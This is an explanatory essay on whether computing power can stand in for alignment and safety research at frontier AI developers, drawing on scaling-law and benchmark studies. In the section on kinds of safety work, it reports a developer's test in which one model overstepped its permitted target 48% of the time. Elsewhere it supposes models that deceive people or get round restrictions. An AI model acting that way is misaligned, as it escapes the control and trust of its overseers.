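# Whether compute can substitute for alignment and safety research in frontier AI development

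## Compute, safety research and what it takes to be competitive

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, prove theorems and do office work on instruction. A handful of companies do it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and most of these companies also employ researchers who study how to keep the models safe. How much they put into each varies widely. Some developers have spent heavily on compute and little on safety research, and some of those have come close to the best models. This has led to the argument that enough compute can substitute for most safety research.

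### Training and what it costs in compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer's computers adjust until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this adjusting takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual designs a simple approximation works well:

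C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek reported about 14.8 trillion training tokens for its base model. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This approximation is fairly close to the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for the finished model in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 260 years to perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and 2,000 such chips would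 need about seven weeks.

Two developers can use the same number of operations and get models of different quality, because one may have better methods or data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

Developers keep buying more chips largely because of scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. When developers multiply the compute by a fixed factor, and divide the increase sensibly between more parameters and more text, the model's error in predicting text shrinks by a roughly fixed proportion, down to a floor that no amount of compute removes. So if one improvement took ten times the compute, the next one of the same proportion takes ten times as much again. Scaling laws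 describe only prediction error. Developers have to measure how much skill at chemistry or programming comes with a given drop in error, and the formula has no term for whether the model does what its developer intended.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, reason through problems and use tools. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers put around a hundred times as much compute into pre-training as into post-training. Developers then began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold, so a developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training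 and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. This allowed OpenAI to release GPT-5 in August 2025 with, very likely, less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at coding and search. Such savings can't continue for long, because once post-training is a large part of the total cost, tripling it nearly triples the total.

Developers also shape a model's conduct during post-training, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can make a model more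 helpful or more restrained, depending on which answers the raters favour. An obvious weakness is that the method rewards answers raters approve of, even when those answers are wrong.

Figures for a model's training compute usually cover only the final run, which produces the released model, and leave out the experiments before it, many of which lead nowhere. Working from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, Epoch AI put the company's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It guessed that GPT-4.5's final run cost somewhat under $500 million, less than a tenth of either year's total. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu, two much smaller Chinese developers, also spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

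This matters for safety because safety researchers draw on the same pool of compute. They also train, alter and test models, and while they are using a chip, their colleagues working on capability can't. The pool has grown very fast. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

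### Four activities that all go by the name of safety

Companies use "safety" for at least four kinds of work, and a company can be good at one of them while barely doing another.

Alignment research is work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, describes one such check. OpenAI gives a model a task that is very hard or impossible and looks at whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to touch. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both figures are the company's own, on a test it built after a real incident, and a score of zero doesn't establish whether the tendency is gone or the training merely covered situations like those in the test. Such questions take a long time to settle, and alignment research is the safety activity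 that most plainly takes years. Learning from human comparisons, for instance, began with a 2017 paper on video games and simulated robots and reached a mass product only with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

Dangerous-capability testing examines what harm a model could help to do if someone asked it to or if it went wrong. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, which can find previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. Outsiders also run such tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, without human help. A developer can run existing tests on a new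 model in weeks, but good tests take longer to devise and become less useful over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Safeguards are the filters, refusals and monitoring that limit harm from a model in use, whatever its goals. A typical safeguard is a small second model that reads each request and blocks those that ask how to grow a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's overstepping test illustrates the difference between safeguards and alignment. The 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the model without its production safeguards, so it describes the model's own conduct, whereas customers would have used the model with those safeguards in place. A developer with competent engineers can put basic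 safeguards in place within months, but has to keep improving them indefinitely to stay ahead of people who try to get around them.

Governance within a company means the rules for deciding what to test, what to publish and when not to release a model. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they look for and what they do if they find them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, the source of that "Critical" threshold. Developers also publish a system card with a new model, reporting its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately from safeguards, and has another part on the company's internal use of the models. Staff can draft documents like these in a few weeks, but it takes years to find out whether a company consistently follows its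 framework when competitors are about to release something better.

### What counts as competitive

The quickest way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, but individual benchmarks soon become outdated. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. In the same revision it gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private, because developers can tune a model to public questions.

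A combined index gets round part of the problem. The one with the longest reach is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into a single number per model. The method resembles the statistics behind an IQ test. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness a, each model has a capability c, and the score to expect is an S-shaped function of the gap between capability and difficulty:

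expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

When c equals d, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from every result it has, and requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model. Because the benchmarks overlap, it can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both. The zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index came out, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete in METR's tests.

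| Model | Developer | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |

Bogaart and colleagues gave the two highest figures on 11 November 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The two figures of 166 come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), published in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts it with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

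A difference of a point or two means little, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score stood at 166 when Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, first broke it down by field. The single score also hides differences between fields, since Lee found Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks here too, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do so more aggressively, which would make the index overstate those models' capability. Because the index measures capability, a developer that neglected all four kinds of safety work would lose points only if the neglect also made its models less capable.

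Artificial Analysis has its own index, which consists of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). The order at the top is much the same. In mid-November, Fable 5.2 led and GPT-6.2 Astra was second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google's new Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 points (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google had held first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, although three models from developers outside the leading group beat it on one test of long office projects: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

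Anthropic and OpenAI lead in late 2026, with Google close behind, and a lead can last less than a month. Which of the two is ahead depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering.

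Customers apply a different and in some ways harsher standard. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none did them to the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Customers also consider price. On Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, and many buyers will prefer such a model to the best one available.

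Developers differ far more in revenue than in benchmark scores. In *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (August 2026), the Chinese technology newsletter 未尽研究 put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic above $100 billion, and that of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion. A developer can therefore have a model near the frontier and still be far from competitive as a business. This matters to any company that has to pay for its next training run out of what it earns.

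## The argument and three meanings of substitution

Whether compute can substitute for safety research depends on what the developer is trying to produce. Economists call two inputs substitutes when a producer can use less of one and more of the other and still get the same output. A bakery that buys a mixer can bake as many loaves with fewer people kneading, so the mixer and the kneaders are substitutes. The mixer and the flour are complements, because each is worth more when the bakery has plenty of the other, and the bakery can't make bread without flour however many mixers it has. The mixer wouldn't replace any workers if the bakery were trying to produce a better hygiene rating instead of loaves.

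Many real cases lie somewhere in between, and economists describe them with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to research compute and the labour of AI researchers, which count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1. The difference matters most when one input keeps growing and the other stays fixed. With equal weights, the standard formula is

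Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, L is labour and K is compute. An online post with nearly the same title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the case where ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83, and K stays at 1. Ten times as much labour then multiplies output by 2.8, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 6, and output can never grow more than 32-fold, however much labour is added. If σ is above 1, output has no ceiling, and the producer can do without one of the inputs. To estimate σ for compute and safety research, an economist would first have to choose what to count as output.

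Some writers use "substitution" more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses "safety-for-speed substitution" to describe developers cutting back on safety to move faster. In the economist's sense this is a trade-off, since the developer ends up with more speed and less safety.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that compute can substitute for safety research may mean that a developer with enough chips can build a model at or near the frontier whether or not it studies safety. Strictly, this is substitution only if safety research helps make models capable. If it doesn't, the compute hasn't replaced anything, and the developer has left out work that it didn't need to build such a model.

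A different claim is that more compute makes the model itself behave more safely. A larger or longer-trained model might better understand what people want and make fewer harmful mistakes, so ordinary training would achieve what would otherwise require safety research.

The claim may also be that a developer can use compute to do the safety research itself, by running AI systems that design and carry out experiments in place of human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which nine copies of the company's model Claude worked for five days on how to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. They cost about $18,000 and did far better than two human researchers had done in seven days. The copies' best method gave no statistically significant improvement on a production model, though in a later study Anthropic reports a method that kept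 working on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic also suggests that checking the results could become the bottleneck. If so, checking is the fixed input in the formula above, and extra compute can raise research output only up to a limit.

A developer that automates its safety research is still doing safety research, and the share of its compute that goes to safety rises. The possibility of automation therefore does not justify a developer's decision to keep using its chips for capability work.

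Compute could increase capability even if both of the other claims are false. Suppose a developer reaches the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding compute alone, but its larger models deceive people as often as its smaller ones did, and its automated researchers produce work that nobody can check. The developer is competitive, but its model is unsafe. Conversely, models might become safer as they grow while a developer that relies on compute falls behind rivals with better methods. So when a careless developer releases a highly capable model, this is evidence about capability but provides little evidence about the other two claims.

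### The argument that neglect is affordable

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that a developer with enough compute can stay competitive without safety research. It has to be reconstructed from views that different people hold, and it needs three premises:

1. Compute is the main driver of capability at the frontier.
2. A developer that skips safety work loses little capability by doing so.
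3. Neglecting safety brings no penalty large enough to cost the developer its place.

The premise about compute has statistical support. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 809 language models, scale alone explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and less away from it. The premise is only that compute is the main driver, and any training run can go wrong, so one poor model from a developer with a lot of compute wouldn't refute it. It would be false if developers with the most compute repeatedly produced worse models than rivals with much less. It would also be in doubt if models trained with the same compute differed widely in performance and the developers of the weaker ones couldn't copy whatever made the difference.

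The premise that skipping safety work sacrifices little capability is different from the claim that safety work is cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander, after consulting people who work at AI companies, estimates that the testing recent American bills ask for would cost about 1% of training costs. His figure leaves out most alignment research, and it measures the money a developer saves by skipping the tests rather than the capability it loses. The best test of the premise would be to train the same model twice, with and without alignment work. If the version without it were much worse at tasks that customers pay for, the premise would be false. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, offers weak evidence that it would be worse. According to the reply, Western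 developers use post-training to make their products much nicer to use, while products from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are worse than the models inside them. The evidence is weak because much post-training has nothing to do with safety.

Penalties for neglect could include lost customers, departing staff, lawsuits, a government ban or an accident inside the company. One clear case of a well-equipped developer losing its place through neglect would show that such penalties can be large enough to displace a developer, although it would be hard to rule out ordinary causes such as bad management. The premise also covers only losses that change the developer's position relative to its rivals. In a mathematical model of a race, Tan finds that the size of a disaster has no effect on when the racers choose to deploy if it would hurt them all equally. Neglect could therefore endanger everyone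 even if the developer is right that it won't lose its place.

### Two invented labs

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have equally good methods and finish training their new models on 1 March. Alder has twice as much compute as Birch and spends very little of it on safety.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (units) | 100 | 50 |
| Safety share | 2% | 20% |
| Compute left for capability (units) | 98 | 40 |
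| Testing before release | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Release date | 15 March | 10 May |
| Chance of a serious hidden fault at release | 8% | 2% |

Alexander estimates that ten times the compute gives a lab a lead of one to two years. If we use the midpoint of 18 months, a lab with k times as much compute for capability leads by 18 × log₁₀(k) months. Alder has 98/40, or 2.45, times as much as Birch, so its model is about 7 months ahead. Birch also tests for eight weeks longer, so its customers wait nearly nine months after Alder's release for an equally capable model.

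Most of that lead comes from Alder's chips. If both labs had the same safety share and the same testing period, Alder would still lead by 5.4 months, so its neglect of safety accounts for only about 3.4 months. If Alder bought 22.5% more compute, it could raise its safety share to 20% without giving up any capability. This assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability. If Birch's safety research also made its model more useful, the gap would be smaller.

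The risk figures also assume that one new model in ten starts out with a serious fault, such as a habit of getting round restrictions. Birch's researchers find and repair 80% of these faults and Alder's repair 20%, which leaves a 2% chance of a serious fault for Birch and 8% for Alder. If larger models were safer by themselves, Alder's might start with a 2.5% chance of a fault, which its 20% repair rate would reduce to 2%, the same as Birch's. If compute could do the research, Alder could move 18 units into automated safety work, try to match Birch's repair rate, and keep a capability lead of 5.4 months. But neither possibility follows from Alder being ahead.

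An outsider also couldn't learn much from a smooth release by Alder about whether neglect is safe. If each release has an 8% chance of a serious fault, a single release has a 92% chance of avoiding one, and ten releases have a 43% chance of all avoiding one. Neglecting safety may therefore be a bad bet even if a developer does it for several releases and nothing goes wrong.

### Who argues what

The premise about compute has outspoken supporters. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3, trained in a data centre with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3*, Alberto Romero took the result as proof that "scaling wins over raw cleverness every time". Romero conceded that compute isn't everything and that xAI had an outstanding team, but he didn't discuss safety. After Grok 4 came out in July, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Musk's bet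 on the data centre might be working, which he found remarkable for a company that had started almost from nothing a couple of years earlier.

Romero also compared xAI with DeepSeek, which had built a strong model with about half as many chips by optimising every part of its system. In this comparison, xAI's compute replaced research on efficiency, which is a good example of substitution in the economist's sense. Nathan Lambert's objection in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* also concerns efficiency. Lambert called Grok 3 "a huge technical achievement" but judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still ahead in efficient training. Making up for less efficient methods with more chips doesn't show that chips can make up for missing safety research.

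Among company leaders, Musk has publicly come closest to making the argument. In December 2025, he predicted that within five years xAI would have more AI compute than everyone else combined, Tom's Hardware reported. But he has not argued that compute makes safety research unnecessary. When former employees said in February 2026 that xAI's safety team was defunct, he replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams either, which defends doing safety work without a separate department. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that by September xAI was presenting safety upgrades as part of a new model.

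Some well-placed observers doubt that neglecting safety and adding compute had made xAI competitive at all. A former employee quoted by Futurism said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and called it "stuck in the catch-up phase". By August 2026 opinions had split. The newsletter The Signal said xAI had caught up with OpenAI, but a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said that neither xAI nor Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. An investment strategist told Axios that a company doesn't need the best or most expensive model to succeed. The argument requires less compute if "competitive" is defined by a lower standard like this one.

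Safety researchers at rival companies object on other grounds. After xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Fortune, 2025), they criticized the company for what it had failed to test or publish. Al-Sibai collected their criticisms in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, one of the critics, wrote that "it's not about competition", and they could have made the same criticisms however capable Grok 4 was.

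In online forums, people who raise the view that neglecting safety research does little harm are sometimes anticipating what others might say. One commenter worried in 2025 that sceptics of AI risk would cite xAI to show that skipping safety tests merely offends a few people. Another participant was more pessimistic, arguing that safety research at the leading developers has made almost no progress on the hard parts of alignment, so it matters little which of them does more. If that is right, a developer gives up little safety by neglecting the research, however much compute it has.

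Alexander agrees that the quality of a model depends mainly on compute, but draws the opposite conclusion about safety. He says the United States has ten times China's compute, and calculates that safety rules adding 1 to 2% to the cost of training would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. By his numbers, a developer with a large lead in compute gains almost nothing by skipping safety tests.

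## How much capability compute buys

The premise about compute relies heavily on an estimate that scale accounts for 80 to 90% of frontier performance. The estimate comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether the leading developers have methods that their rivals lack or simply more chips.

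### A regression on 809 models

For each model they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as 6ND. Because a score can't exceed 100%, they converted it to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which are 0 for a score of 50%, about 1.4 for 80% and 2.2 for 90%. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

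The period term depends on the model's release date and captures better methods that the whole field adopted. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models. Ten developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have their own term, and the rest share three. The model term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as the effect of unusual fine-tuning or a training run that went badly.

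β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50% would move from 0 to 0.79, which is a score of about 69%. A model at 80% would reach about 90%.

The same coefficient, 0.79, converts the other terms into amounts of compute. The period term is 0.69 higher for the latest models than for the earliest, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute for a given score as one in late 2024. DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Among the ten named developers, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and period, so even a company with good methods can produce a very inefficient model.

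### A third of the variation but most of the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explains about 14%, and nearly half comes down to the individual model. The frontier figure comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, and split each score into its terms. Compute made up 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. The rise from 30.2% to 84.6% breaks down as follows, with rounding:

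| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

By one estimate, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than the 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency. The added compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size, which offset part of the gain.

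The share is lower across all models partly because many are variants of one another. The 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data are built on just 211 base models, and each variant is counted as having its base model's compute, so compute can't explain differences between variants of the same model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to a more general reason. For most tasks, the best performance developers can attain with a given amount of pre-training compute follows a stable S-shaped curve, although in mathematics the curve keeps shifting. A developer can easily waste compute and land far below the curve but will struggle to get above it, so the models at the frontier are mostly those whose developers had a lot of compute and used it well.

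The 88% figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate that works out to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, thought that even 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the gain.

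The slope, β, matters more. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at 61 larger models from the major developers, it was 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to only 61%. With the lower slope and the lower figure for GPT-4.5, compute would account for roughly half of the gain, well below 88%. This correction is crude, because a different figure for GPT-4.5 would also change the slope.

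They also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute was an outside estimate. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 against 0.7 for shared progress. But their compute figure for DeepSeek V3 matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of its parameters, and the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual calculation counts only those 37 billion, which makes the figure 18 times lower. DeepSeek V3 then has only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and the contribution of compute falls to about 0.5, less than that of shared progress.

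The analysis rests mainly on one benchmark, although a second version using difficult mathematics problems gave compute a share of 73 to 75%. It also leaves out reasoning models. When the team added the ten it had, including OpenAI's o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

### What a tenfold gap is worth

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide a second way to estimate how much compute raises capability. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the paper uses a smaller scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation shared methods and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of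 training compute, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.3, or 0.39. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year, so a tenfold compute advantage equaled about eight months of progress, somewhat less than the one to two years that Alexander assumed.

Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as another, and the one with less gets a fourfold gain in efficiency from distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. The gap in effective compute shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold.

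| | Effective compute gap | Leader's MMLU-Pro score when the follower has 50% | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 10× | 69% | 8 months |
| With a fourfold gain | 2.5× | 58% | 3 months |

A three-month lag is close to that of the best downloadable models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match scores proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The match with the table may be luck, because the value of compute differed by more than half between the Llama generations, and the lag also depends on the skill tested. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind in October.

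### Waiting for better methods

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can also wait. As methods and data improve, any given capability takes less compute, so the smaller developer can eventually build what the leader has today, though the leader will have more capable systems by then.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers it from the falling price of running downloadable models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues compare capability with training compute. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reviews the evidence and gives a best guess that includes post-training. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any developer has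 needed to match an existing capability. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, including Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive the result because almost any later model looks efficient beside them.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time to make up a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 25 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | 22 months |
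| Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1–50×) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× (range 2–50×) | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 7–10 months |

The times assume that the smaller developer buys no more chips and gets every improvement as soon as anyone does. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that leading companies may keep some of their methods and data secret, which would slow everyone else down.

Improvements in methods may also be worth less to a developer with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern model one at a time, such as the optimiser or the method for tracking word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the changes accounted for less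 than a twofold gain in efficiency, and all of them together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing efficiency only when they varied the scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Dividing compute more evenly between parameters and text also produced a gain that grows with scale. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could explain, measured in logarithms. They conclude that progress in methods has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones.

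Their largest models had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP but the conclusions extend to 10²³, which Ho calls "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Ho also thinks better data explains much of the progress. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more valuable over time, as it should if methods increasingly favour scale, and found a slight rise that was not statistically significant. Even if the pattern is real, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. In that case, a developer that worked on small models might find improvements that the leaders have missed.

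### Innovating, copying and distilling

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considered three ways developers that spend far less might keep up. Each has to help them more than it helps the leaders, because doubling everyone's efficiency would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

Smaller developers don't obviously have an advantage in inventing better methods. A shortage of compute does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek devised a simpler kind of reinforcement learning and a form of attention that needs less memory. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and the leading developers can pay for more of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came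 from Google or OpenAI.

Followers can copy a leader's results quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, scoring about 80% where the original scored 90%, and several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Published safety methods can be copied too. A follower that knows what worked for the leader can also skip many failed experiments, so Epoch AI expects it could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. But a new training run still takes perhaps three months, during which the leader advances, and leaders also copy others, especially developers that publish their models.

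Distillation helps the follower most, because the leader has no better model to learn from. It also needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Smaller models lose more of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 62.1% for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% for one with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would let them.

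Distillation has since become a political issue. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, and that analysts thought this only partly explained the companies' progress. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to offset limits on chips. At least some developers with too few chips evidently use other companies' models as a substitute for computing power.

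It is much harder to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations about how many exchanges they had with Claude: more than 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Yet Moonshot built Kimi K3, which scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and DeepSeek's R1 had come within about three points of the best American model in January 2025. The counts are minimums for different periods and cover only Anthropic's models, but nothing in them suggests that the heaviest users of distillation built the most capable models. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese developers' own engineering.

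People who train models tend to think distillation matters less than it did. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers use it mainly early in post-training, to give a model its first examples of good reasoning. The model then learns from its own attempts through a long process of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of its final performance. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from experience at the AI company Zyphra, also attributes the real leaps in capability to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert does expect large gains from distillation when a developer enters a field where it has little experience. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged".

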